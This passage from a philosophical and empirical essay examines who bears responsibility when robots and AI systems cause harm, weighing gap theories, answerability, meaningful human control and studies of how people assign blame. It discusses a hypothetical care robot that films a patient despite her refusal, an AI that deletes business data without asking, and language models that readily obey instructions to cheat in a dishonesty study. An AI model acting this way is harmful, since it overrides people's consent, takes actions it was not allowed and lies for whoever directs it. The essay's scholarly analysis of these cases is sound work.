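Matthias concludes that society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep average waiting times as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

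The third premise is the weak point, because a manufacturer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance of it. Matthias points out that a system that learns by trial and error must make errors, so the lift's manufacturer knows that somebody will have a long wait, but not who or when. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate matter.

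In the version of the patient's case where the robot learns its behavior, the firm couldn't have predicted that the robot would ignore her that night. But the firm let it learn how to treat a refusal from nurses' corrections, and could easily have foreseen that it might learn the wrong lesson. The fifth premise is also too broad to excuse the firm. Hospitals may be unable to give up learning machines, but they can insist that a robot doesn't learn its own rules about consent.

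Almost twenty years later, Matthias put more emphasis on corporate power. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Sparrow's process of elimination

Sparrow imagines an armed drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It makes no targeting error. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow looks for someone to try in the drone's place:

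- **The programmers.** If they warned the military that the drone might choose bad targets, they are not at fault for the risk. The drone also learns from experience, so they can neither predict nor control its choices. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
- **The commanding officer.** The officer's orders influence the drone but don't determine which targets it picks. Blaming the officer would mean blaming someone for actions they couldn't control.
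- **The drone.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could suffer in the right way. It would need inner states as complex as a person's, and a way of expressing them that made moral demands on people.

The drone is thus too autonomous for its makers and commander to be responsible, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical for the foreseeable future. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes this conclusion as the classic statement of the problem.

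This last step relies on Sparrow's principle that someone must be responsible for each death in war, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He also holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. In his view, accidents for which nobody is responsible are regrettable and sometimes unavoidable, but a weapon that typically causes such deaths is unacceptable.

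Sparrow also assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even for people. If a security firm knowingly hires a violent guard who then beats a visitor, the guard acted autonomously, but the firm is also to blame. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly argues that an army's chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for autonomous weapons.

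### Control over risk, and supervision

Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's argument about the commander. He argues that a commander who can't control a particular harm still controls the risk of it by deciding whether to deploy the weapon (reported in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*). The same reasoning applies to the firm that let its robot learn how to treat refusals.

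Sparrow could answer that being responsible for a risk is less serious than being responsible for a killing. An officer who took a small and reasonable risk seems innocent, and even a reckless officer hasn't decided to massacre prisoners. This is a fair reply in the case of the drone that kills based on its own calculations, but it is less convincing for the care robot, because the patient's complaint is that the firm and the hospital exposed her to such a risk.

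The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that self-driving cars and military robots act as junior partners in a collaboration with people, rather than alone, as they are usually pictured. They have a kind of agency, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but people give them those goals, supervise them and can stop them or change how they work. These people are responsible for what the machines do in the way an adult is responsible for what a child does under the adult's direction. The main supervisor of a self-driving car may be the company that monitors and updates its software, not the person in the seat.

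In the filming case, Nyholm's view would have us look to whoever set the robot's task and could correct it, probably the hospital for the task and the firm for the software. The nurse on duty is also a supervisor, but she cannot supervise the robot in practice if she has forty patients and receives no alert when one of them refuses to be filmed. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was better placed than that nurse because she could have watched the road, but the company had still given her a job that people do badly.

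People who want to ban or restrict autonomous weapons often demand *meaningful human control* over them. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in the machine's design or use understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour. Having a person operate the machine directly is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition.

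The care robot that keeps filming tracks the hospital's reasons for monitoring falls but not the patient's reasons for wanting privacy. So whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, and the hospital and the patient may well disagree. The tracing condition is easier to apply. The robot fails it if the firm's engineers thought consent was the hospital's job and the hospital thought the robot handled it.

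Meaningful human control works better as a requirement for designers than as a way to assign blame afterwards. If a robot lacks it, then under the theory something was wrong with how the system was set up, but it still has to be determined who should have set it up better.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four separate gaps and proposed meaningful human control as a way to address all of them. The examples in the table apply their distinctions to the filming case.

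| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Nobody decided to film this patient against her will |
| Moral accountability | People who understand their own and others' part well enough to explain it | The nurse can't tell the patient why the robot ignored her |
| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain | The hospital can't tell an inspector how the robot treats refusals |
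| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duties beforehand | The engineers never thought of consent as their concern |

In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) objects to putting all four under one name, because solving one can leave another unsolved. Software that explains its decisions would help the hospital satisfy the inspector, but there might still be nobody to blame. That seems right, and it is a good reason to consider the four separately when deciding what to fix. The patient may care most about an explanation and a change to the camera, and both are possible even if no one is to blame.

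### Answering for harm without being to blame

Goetze accepts that often nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that some people should take responsibility for it anyway. When a small child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents are not to blame, but people still expect them to apologise and help clean up. Goetze calls this kind of relationship *moral entanglement*, which arises when someone can't clearly separate their own agency from the behaviour of another person, animal or machine.

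Engineers are entangled with their robots in this way because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is complete. In the filming case, the engineers should apologise to the patient, explain what happened and change the robot. They would owe her this even if they had taken reasonable care.

Entanglement comes in degrees, and Goetze thinks the duty to take responsibility is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, as parenthood usually does. This is the least convincing part of the view, because it implies that an engineer who sees the job as just a salary owes the patient less than one who takes pride in it, and the patient has no reason to accept that. How much the engineer influenced the robot's behaviour seems a better measure of the duty.

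In the 2024 article *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. Kiener defines responsibility as having to answer for something, and proposes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

In the main example, from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through pure bad luck, despite having fulfilled an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an account from the driver, who would wrong them by calling the death bad luck and walking away. "I did my best, but I failed" might be a sufficient answer. Goetze uses the same example but thinks the driver has reason to take on a responsibility the driver does not already have.

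Kiener's condition covers many people in the case of a robot, because engineers, testers, managers and operators all contribute and each has some obligation to prevent harm. None of them can escape responsibility by blaming the others. Similarly, if two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death, not half responsible.

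Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because calling everyone to account is impractical and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Somebody could resolve it by volunteering. But Kiener also accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. If so, starting with them isn't arbitrary. The patient could reasonably go to the hospital first and the firm next, and leave the engineer who calibrated the microphone alone.

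Kiener's account also needs extending to cover this case properly. The nurse failed to confirm the patient's request but didn't start the camera, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties about responsibility for omissions. Most robot supervisors will be involved in harm through this kind of failure.

A more serious objection is that having to answer for harm falls short of being blamed for it, so a gap in blame might remain. Kiener replies that if people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why anyone would need more, though an inquiry may still uncover faults that deserve blame. This reply is persuasive for honest accidents, but less so for a firm that explains itself each time a patient is filmed without changing the camera rule.

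### The wish to punish

In 2016, John Danaher argued that humans have an innate desire to punish wrongdoing, and that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment. He called the result a *retribution gap*. The gap could remain even if someone took responsibility and paid compensation. People may satisfy their desire by punishing a scapegoat, perhaps whoever was closest to the machine.

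Steven Kraaijeveld replied that the desire to punish is a poor guide to who deserves punishment, and that people can learn to control it. This seems correct as a point about justice, since a patient's fury doesn't make the night nurse guilty. But a hospital still has to deal with the fury, and Danaher's warning about scapegoats applies even if the desire to punish is mistaken.

Oimann and Tollon think much of this debate repeats an older one about what responsibility is. Before Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", philosophers usually assumed that a person must *be* responsible, through capacities such as free will, before others may *hold* them responsible. Many philosophers read Strawson as reversing this order, so that practices such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness determine who is responsible.

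Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by whether they ground responsibility in capacities or in social practice. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who believe in the responsibility gap, ground responsibility in capacities. So do Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich, whom Oimann and Tollon count as sceptics about the gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh ground responsibility in social practice and also deny the gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held the practice-based view and believed in the gap.

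This helps to explain why the two camps rarely engage with each other. But the practice-based view has its own difficulty, because psychologists have found that people are willing to blame robots. If practices of blame determine who is responsible, robots might be responsible simply because people resent them. Defenders usually add that the resentment has to be fitting, but it is hard to see how they could say when it is fitting without mentioning what its target knew and could control. In the filming case, the two camps would probably agree about a firm that knew its camera would ignore refusals.

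### The robot as a candidate

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. It must interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. A machine that meets these conditions is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They distinguished being *accountable* for a harmful action, as its source, from being *responsible* for it, in the sense of deserving blame. People can deal with an accountable machine by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

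The care robot that learned to ignore refusals probably qualifies as an agent on this account. The robot that waits for a nurse's confirmation may not, at least in its use of the camera, because its rule never changes. Calling the learning robot accountable helps the hospital identify which machine to fix, but doesn't establish who wronged the patient.

Christian List sets a higher standard. In earlier work with Philip Pettit, he proposed three conditions for holding any agent responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options in moral terms, and have the control needed to choose between them. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet these conditions. He compares AI systems with companies and states, which people already hold responsible although they have no feelings of their own.

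Some robots are now closer to making moral judgements than robots were when most of this literature appeared. A care robot run by a good language model can discuss whether filming the patient was wrong, and might give a better answer than an exhausted nurse, though it is open to dispute whether this amounts to moral judgement. In the specified version, however, the robot never had a choice about the camera, so it fails List's conditions regardless of how well it can discuss the question.

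Goetze doubts that blaming a machine can achieve anything. Blame is supposed to get the wrongdoer to recognise a moral reason. Engineers can penalise a robot in training so that it behaves better, but this resembles retraining a dangerous dog. The objection would no longer hold if a robot came to understand moral reasons and act on them. Goetze claims this would require artificial general intelligence, but that is a claim about engineering, not about what responsibility means.

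Joanna Bryson, who helped write the EPSRC principles, raised a different objection in a 2010 chapter with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should Be Slaves". Bryson argued that people design, own and direct robots, and that calling robots persons encourages people to misplace responsibility. The argument would apply even to a very capable robot, because somebody decided to build it that way.

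Bryson's worry is practical and doesn't show that a robot could never be responsible. If Kiener is right about the two assassins, the firm is no less responsible when the robot is responsible too. But firms would have good reason to pretend otherwise, so a hospital should be suspicious of a manufacturer that wants its robot to share the blame, especially if the robot has no money and nothing to lose.

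### When the harm was in the specification

Matthias and Sparrow both assume that makers can't predict how their machines will behave, so the gap argument is hard to apply to a robot that does what its specification requires. The firm that kept the camera running until a nurse confirmed a refusal knew what the robot would do, and could have chosen an immediate stop. Tesla's engineers knew their cars would roll past stop signs, and Uber's knew the software would wait a second before emergency braking.

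Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its programmer tuned it to almost never miss a cancer, so it raises more false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great distress. Matthias says the programmer made the best choice available and so isn't responsible for the false alarms. But the programmer knew about this trade-off and controlled it. A good reason justifies the choice, and giving that reason is a way of answering for the harm, so the programmer is still answerable for it.

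If a harm follows from the specification, the main issue is whether choosing that specification was defensible. The firm might argue that confused patients were switching off their monitoring and then falling. The patient might reply that an alarm at the nurses' station would have protected those patients without filming anyone who had refused.

Responsibility is still hard to assign when many people write a specification, as is often the case. Da Silva discusses a puzzle about committees that applies here. Suppose three people at the firm decide whether the camera should stay on until a nurse confirms a refusal. They agree to adopt this rule only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

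| | Would an immediate stop endanger confused patients? | Will nurses usually respond within minutes? | Is a few minutes of unwanted filming acceptable? | Supports the rule overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nursing adviser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee adopts the rule although every member opposes it, so each can later truthfully tell the patient that they thought it was a bad idea. This looks like a responsibility gap, but it has nothing to do with autonomy or machine learning, because the same committee could have created the same gap when deciding about a device as simple as a bedside lamp.

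The procedure gives the members little excuse, because they chose it, saw the result and could have objected before the robot went on sale. The nursing adviser, who expected nurses to respond slowly, had particular reason to object. If one person would be to blame for releasing the rule in those circumstances, it is hard to see why three people who each understood it would not be.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody understands the whole system. One engineer knows that the camera waits for confirmation, and a salesperson knows that the hospital has one nurse on duty at night, but they never speak. Neither could have foreseen that the camera would film all night. Da Silva describes a similar failure on a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual whose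 fault seemed serious enough for a fitting penalty.

Even when information about a danger is scattered across a robotics firm, somebody is usually in charge of bringing it together, or of making sure that someone does. If the firm has no such person, its executives are responsible for not appointing one. A gap in responsibility remains only if the firm had sensible procedures, everyone followed them, and still nobody noticed the dangerous combination. Such cases surely happen, but they are much rarer than cases in which many people each knew enough to ask a question and didn't.

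### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that responsibility gaps are unavoidable in some groups of humans and AI systems. In their model, an accountability framework divides the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. It must satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** Anyone who has a share must have had a causal effect on the outcome.
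2. **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one share must reach some minimum size.
4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI systems, such as a nurse who corrects a robot that adapts to her corrections. Each AI system in the loop has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies how often the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above $1 - \Lambda$. The foreseeability bound then limits each share to $1 - \Lambda$, so in a loop of $n$ members the shares add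 up to at most $n(1 - \Lambda)$. That is less than 1, and so violates completeness, whenever

$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For one nurse and one robot, the threshold is 0.5. If the robot scores 0.6, the nurse and the robot can each have at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and a fifth of it belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked 3,000 randomly generated groups, and all fell on the predicted side of the threshold. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent with itself.

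Attributability is plausible for blame, though Goetze would let people take responsibility for harm they didn't cause. Non-vacuity is harmless, and the proof doesn't need it. The other two axioms are much harder to accept.

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the stranger dies, the man is fully to blame. But he could foresee only a one-in-six chance of death, so the foreseeability bound limits his share of the blame to a sixth. Nobody else caused the death, so completeness fails. The axioms therefore contradict each other in a case with one human and no AI. In ordinary moral thinking, foreseeing a serious risk can be enough for full blame, even if the harm was unlikely.

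Under completeness, responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided up, and Kiener's assassin example counts against that view. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal doctrine of joint and several liability in support of completeness. But that doctrine lets an injured person demand the whole sum from any one of several defendants, so it fits Kiener's view better than theirs. They do accept that assigning responsibility to groups might avoid the problem, and that the problem disappears if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome.

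The step that limits foresight to $1 - \Lambda$ also fails. Suppose an AI system picks one of a hundred routes for reasons nobody else can see, and 99 of those routes end in a crash. Nobody can predict which route it will choose, but anyone who knows the routes can foresee a crash with 99% probability. The step confuses a particular event with a kind of event, the same mistake that weakens Matthias's argument.

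The model also allows AI systems to hold shares of responsibility. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital loop with two AI systems and one doctor falls safely below the threshold. A framework could give two-thirds of the responsibility there to the software and still count as legitimate, though a patient's family would be unlikely to agree.

For robots, the proof's most damaging assumption is that nobody outside the loop, including the designer, can affect the outcome. In the filming case, the loop consists of the nurse and the robot, so the firm that designed the robot would count as having no effect on the filming. Tibebu and Shemtaga get this result by treating each member's behaviour as given. But the firm decided how the robot responds to a refusal, and it could have made the camera stop when the patient asked.

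## Whom people blame when a machine does harm

The patient, the newspapers or a jury may blame the nurse even if a philosopher would hold the firm responsible for its camera rule. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame in such cases for over a decade, mostly by giving them short stories about accidents and asking them to rate or divide the blame. These experiments can't establish who deserves blame, but they can help predict who will get it, which is useful to know before taking a job supervising a robot.

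### Sacrificing one person to save four

In 2015 Bertram Malle of Brown University and colleagues published the first comparison of how people judge humans and robots in the same moral dilemma. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a runaway train carrying four miners in a coal mine. Either a repairman or a repair robot could let the train crash, killing all four, or switch it to a side track, where it would kill one other miner.

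Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was allowed to divert the train, but blamed him more for doing so than for leaving the switch alone.

A year later, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, reported three more studies with a similar pattern. The pattern appeared when people saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot but not when they saw a humanoid one. It also depends on the dilemma. In a 2014 study where one person's death was the means of saving the others, people blamed both the human and the robot more for acting than for doing nothing. This suggests that people do not always want robots to maximise the number of lives saved.

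Still, the mine result is awkward for designers. A robot with a hard constraint against killing would leave the switch alone, and people would blame it more than they would blame a man who did the same. Yet a codified norm may require that constraint. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving declared it prohibited "to offset victims against one another", as Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. People might therefore blame a car for following the commission's rule.

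### Crashes with two drivers and crashes with one

Most real crashes involve mistakes, not dilemmas. Awad and colleagues ran five studies about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. The main driver steers, while the second watches and is supposed to step in if the main driver makes an error. Either driver can be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human watches. Toyota's Guardian reverses these roles.

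In some stories the car was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only that driver made a mistake. In the first study, a driver who had done nothing wrong scored about 20 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility, and one who had made the mistake scored about 83. These scores did not differ reliably between human and machine drivers.

In the other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. The human then got more blame than the machine in all five studies:

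| Participants | Type of story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online workers | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 382 online workers | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 389 online workers | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 375 online workers | Imitation news report | 10.7 |
| 2,000 people representative of the US population | Imitation news report | 2.6 |

The last study had by far the best sample and found the smallest difference, 2.6 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 4 points. It had the same set-up as the fourth study, which found a difference of 10.7 points, so the drop probably comes from who took part and not from the stories. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that regulators may need to set safety standards instead. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that worry. Jurors also hear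 far more detail than a short story gives, and have to agree with one another.

Comparing a machine that has a human partner with a machine on its own gives a larger effect. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 75.6, compared with 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was watching. A firm may therefore get less blame by keeping a human in the car, even one who adds little safety.

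Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) got what looks like the opposite result in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In their two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, each person read five or six stories about crashes in which the car had only one driver. The driver was either human in all of a participant's stories or a machine in all of them, and both made the same mistakes. Overall, participants blamed the machine more.

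Participants also blamed both human and machine drivers most for mistakes in simple situations. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones. Franklin and colleagues give a norm conflict as an example of a novel situation: a car can pass a stationary vehicle only by illegally crossing the central line. In novel situations, people blamed the machine more than a human, even though it had never encountered the problem before. For simple situations in the second study, the difference between human and machine was inconclusive.

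Participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving, which counts against the explanation that people expect machines to drive better and are more disappointed when they don't. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how well they expect them to drive. They admit that the differences may look small, but argue that the press and social influence would magnify them. They did not test this.

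The two sets of results are compatible because they compare different things. In Awad and colleagues' stories, a human and a machine failed together, so participants could shift blame from one to the other. Franklin and colleagues' stories had no second driver to blame. People might well blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake made alone, but blame the machine less than they otherwise would when a human shares the failure. The samples also differed, since the first set of studies used Americans and the second included people from the UK.

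Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found neither bias. In two studies, people blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In a third, the more people blamed one partner, the less they blamed the other. These results support the idea that blame moves between partners, but not that it moves towards humans in particular.

How a firm presents its machine may also affect whom people blame. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner when it was portrayed as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when it was portrayed as non-autonomous. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises research from Sookmyung Women's University in South Korea, which found that people who see an AI as human-like blame it more and the humans involved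 less. A firm could therefore deflect blame by giving its robot a face and advertising its independence, which is another reason for the EPSRC principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

### What mock jurors did with a machine's share of the fault

People can blame a robot in a survey without deciding who pays, but jurors have to decide, since a machine can't be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the machine's share of the fault when people learn that it can't be a defendant. Their cases involve generative AI (software that produces things such as text or voices on request), not robots.

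In one study, 199 Americans recruited online served as mock jurors, and each received two of four stories. In the first, a scam used a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man with a prior kidney problem got an AI's weight-loss plan from a friend. In the third, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI. In the fourth, an AI deleted business data on a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

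The experiment had three phases:

1. Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it (the *deployer*) and the AI itself.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law might turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the result.

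In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Jurors blamed the AI in about 40% of the manuscript cases and 37% of the data-loss cases, where the stories made the deployer a cause of the harm. They blamed it less often in the stories where the deployer was not a cause, at 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on its maker. People who saw the AI systems they use every day as more human-like were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

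Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three jurors in the manuscript case show why it is hard to count. All three gave the same answer in the first phase and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
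| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer, so none of it went to the victim or the user. Juror C clearly shifted blame to the victim and the user, and also reduced the deployer's share. Juror B is harder to classify, because the victim's and the user's shares both rose, but only because B scaled up everyone's share in proportion.

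Let $a$ be the AI's share, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the deployer's shares in the first and second phases. The *absolute* measure assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, and counts whatever it doesn't take:

$$L_{\text{abs}} = (D_1 + a) - D_2$$

The *proportional* measure compares the deployer's new share with what it would be if the juror had simply rescaled:

$$L_{\text{prop}} = \frac{100\,D_1}{100 - a} - D_2$$

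For juror B, the absolute leakage is $55 - 47 = 8$ points, but the proportional leakage is about zero. For juror C, the figures are 25 and 17 points. Ignoring very small shifts, Nguyen and colleagues counted the cases in which fault leaked:

| Measure | To the victim only | To the user only | To both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 23 | 31 | 17 | 71 of 97 (73%) |
| Proportional | 10 | 13 | 3 | 26 of 95 (27%) |

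The higher figure depends on a view about how the AI's fault ought to be redistributed. Nguyen and colleagues support this view by noting that an employer normally takes on an employee's fault, but they don't commit themselves to it. American courts usually use proportional rescaling to redistribute the share of a defendant who can't pay, so 27% is the better estimate of how often jurors actively moved fault towards the victim or the user. Even that may be too high, because some of these jurors may simply have changed their minds. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, which would have shown how often that happens.

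Leakage can be expensive for the victim. If a court reduces compensation in line with the victim's own fault, juror C's change from 10% to 25% would cost someone with a $100,000 loss another $15,000. Some legal rules give a victim nothing above a certain level of fault, while others make a defendant above a threshold liable for all the damages. Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors one of these rules in the third phase to see whether they would adjust their findings to avoid its effect. Very few did. Fault crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned such a rule. In one of the ten, the juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the compensation, and repeated their earlier reasons.

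These results may not transfer fully to robots. In every story, jurors could fault the victim for something, such as ignoring the emails about backups. A patient whose care robot films her undressing after she has told it to stop has done nothing comparable, so less fault would probably shift to her. More might shift to the nurse who never confirmed her request. The jurors also worked alone, without lawyers or deliberation.

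### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The operator then protects the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and their press coverage, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Such cases can show that this happens, but not how often.

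Awad and colleagues' results support only part of Elish's idea, though the two are often cited together. People blamed the human more than the machine when both drivers failed. But the human in the stories could have swerved just as the machine could, so the results don't show that people blame a human who has little control.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a more direct test, in which participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash after the automation failed, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. According to the paper, drivers lose this ability because people are bad at staying alert while they watch a machine work, and their minds wander even if they aren't using a phone. When they have to take over, they need time to understand what is happening on the road, and a sudden failure may not leave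 them any.

People even give some blame to passengers in fully automated cars, who have no control. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the 2020 paper, suggests that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility by getting in. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research suggesting a similar reason, that people expect occupants to foresee possible harm. But participants in the 2018 paper also gave some blame to the makers of ordinary cars that a human had crashed, so some of the blame given to passengers may reflect reluctance to give anyone a score of zero.

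When the machine was the only driver at fault in a story, people didn't shift the blame to its human partner. This is the best evidence against a strong version of Elish's idea. A human seems to take the blame for a machine only if they have also failed in some way. Supervisors meet this condition whenever the machine does harm, because they have failed to stop it. Uber's safety driver in Tempe, the only person convicted over the crash, failed more seriously, because she was looking away from the road.

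Nguyen and colleagues connect blame leakage to the crumple zone, and their results partly fit it. The user's share rose in 48 of 97 cases by the absolute measure and in 16 of 95 by the proportional one. But the editor chose to give the manuscript to an AI, and had more control than a safety driver whose employer designed the job. Fault also leaked to victims, who weren't operating anything.

None of these experiments tests whether firms create crumple zones on purpose. EPIC, a professional community of ethnographers, describes Elish's idea as covering both accidental and intentional cases. Intent matters more for moral responsibility than for the supervisor's chances of being blamed, because a firm that keeps a supervisor mainly to take the blame wrongs that person as well as the victim.

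Most of the driving stories also involve a machine that made a mistake, so they provide little evidence of how people would divide the blame for a robot that broke a norm exactly as its designer intended. In the filming case, a patient who learned that the firm had chosen the camera rule might blame the nurse much less.

### Delegating by rule and by goal

An operator can take the blame for what a machine does, but can also use a machine to avoid feeling guilty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people privately saw ten die rolls and reported the results. Players earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest player earned about 35 cents on average and one who always reported a six earned 60 cents.

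In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each roll. Others chose a set of examples to train it on, which could be honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", with five positions in between. In a second study, 801 people took part and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and the results were very similar:

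| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A person who instructs a machine "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly deny having asked for a lie. Turning a dial towards profit also produces a lie, but the person doesn't have to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues think this makes people feel less guilty about cheating.

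The 15% needs some care, though, because a player counted as honest only if they chose the accuracy end of the dial, one of seven positions. Someone who set the dial at random would do that 14% of the time, so people who were careless or unsure would look like cheats. Someone who chose at random among the three sets of examples would count as honest 33% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial, so the way they sorted people can't explain the whole effect. The sums of money were also tiny, and the game involved no patient who might come to harm.

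When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they would have earned more by following instructions, but the language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly obeyed. Those models are now old, so their obedience is weak evidence about current ones. The most effective safeguard was a forceful ban on the specific kind of cheating, placed in the user's instructions, which requires someone to foresee the cheating.

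The results about goals matter more for people who operate robots. A hospital manager who would never order a delivery robot through a restricted door might still set it to "fastest delivery" and not ask how it saves time. The safeguards around refusals and overrides would do little here, because they work on orders, and a goal may contain no order for the robot to refuse. Drivers who choose Tesla's "Mad Max" profile are in a similar position, since they can ask for faster driving without explicitly telling the car to break the speed limit.

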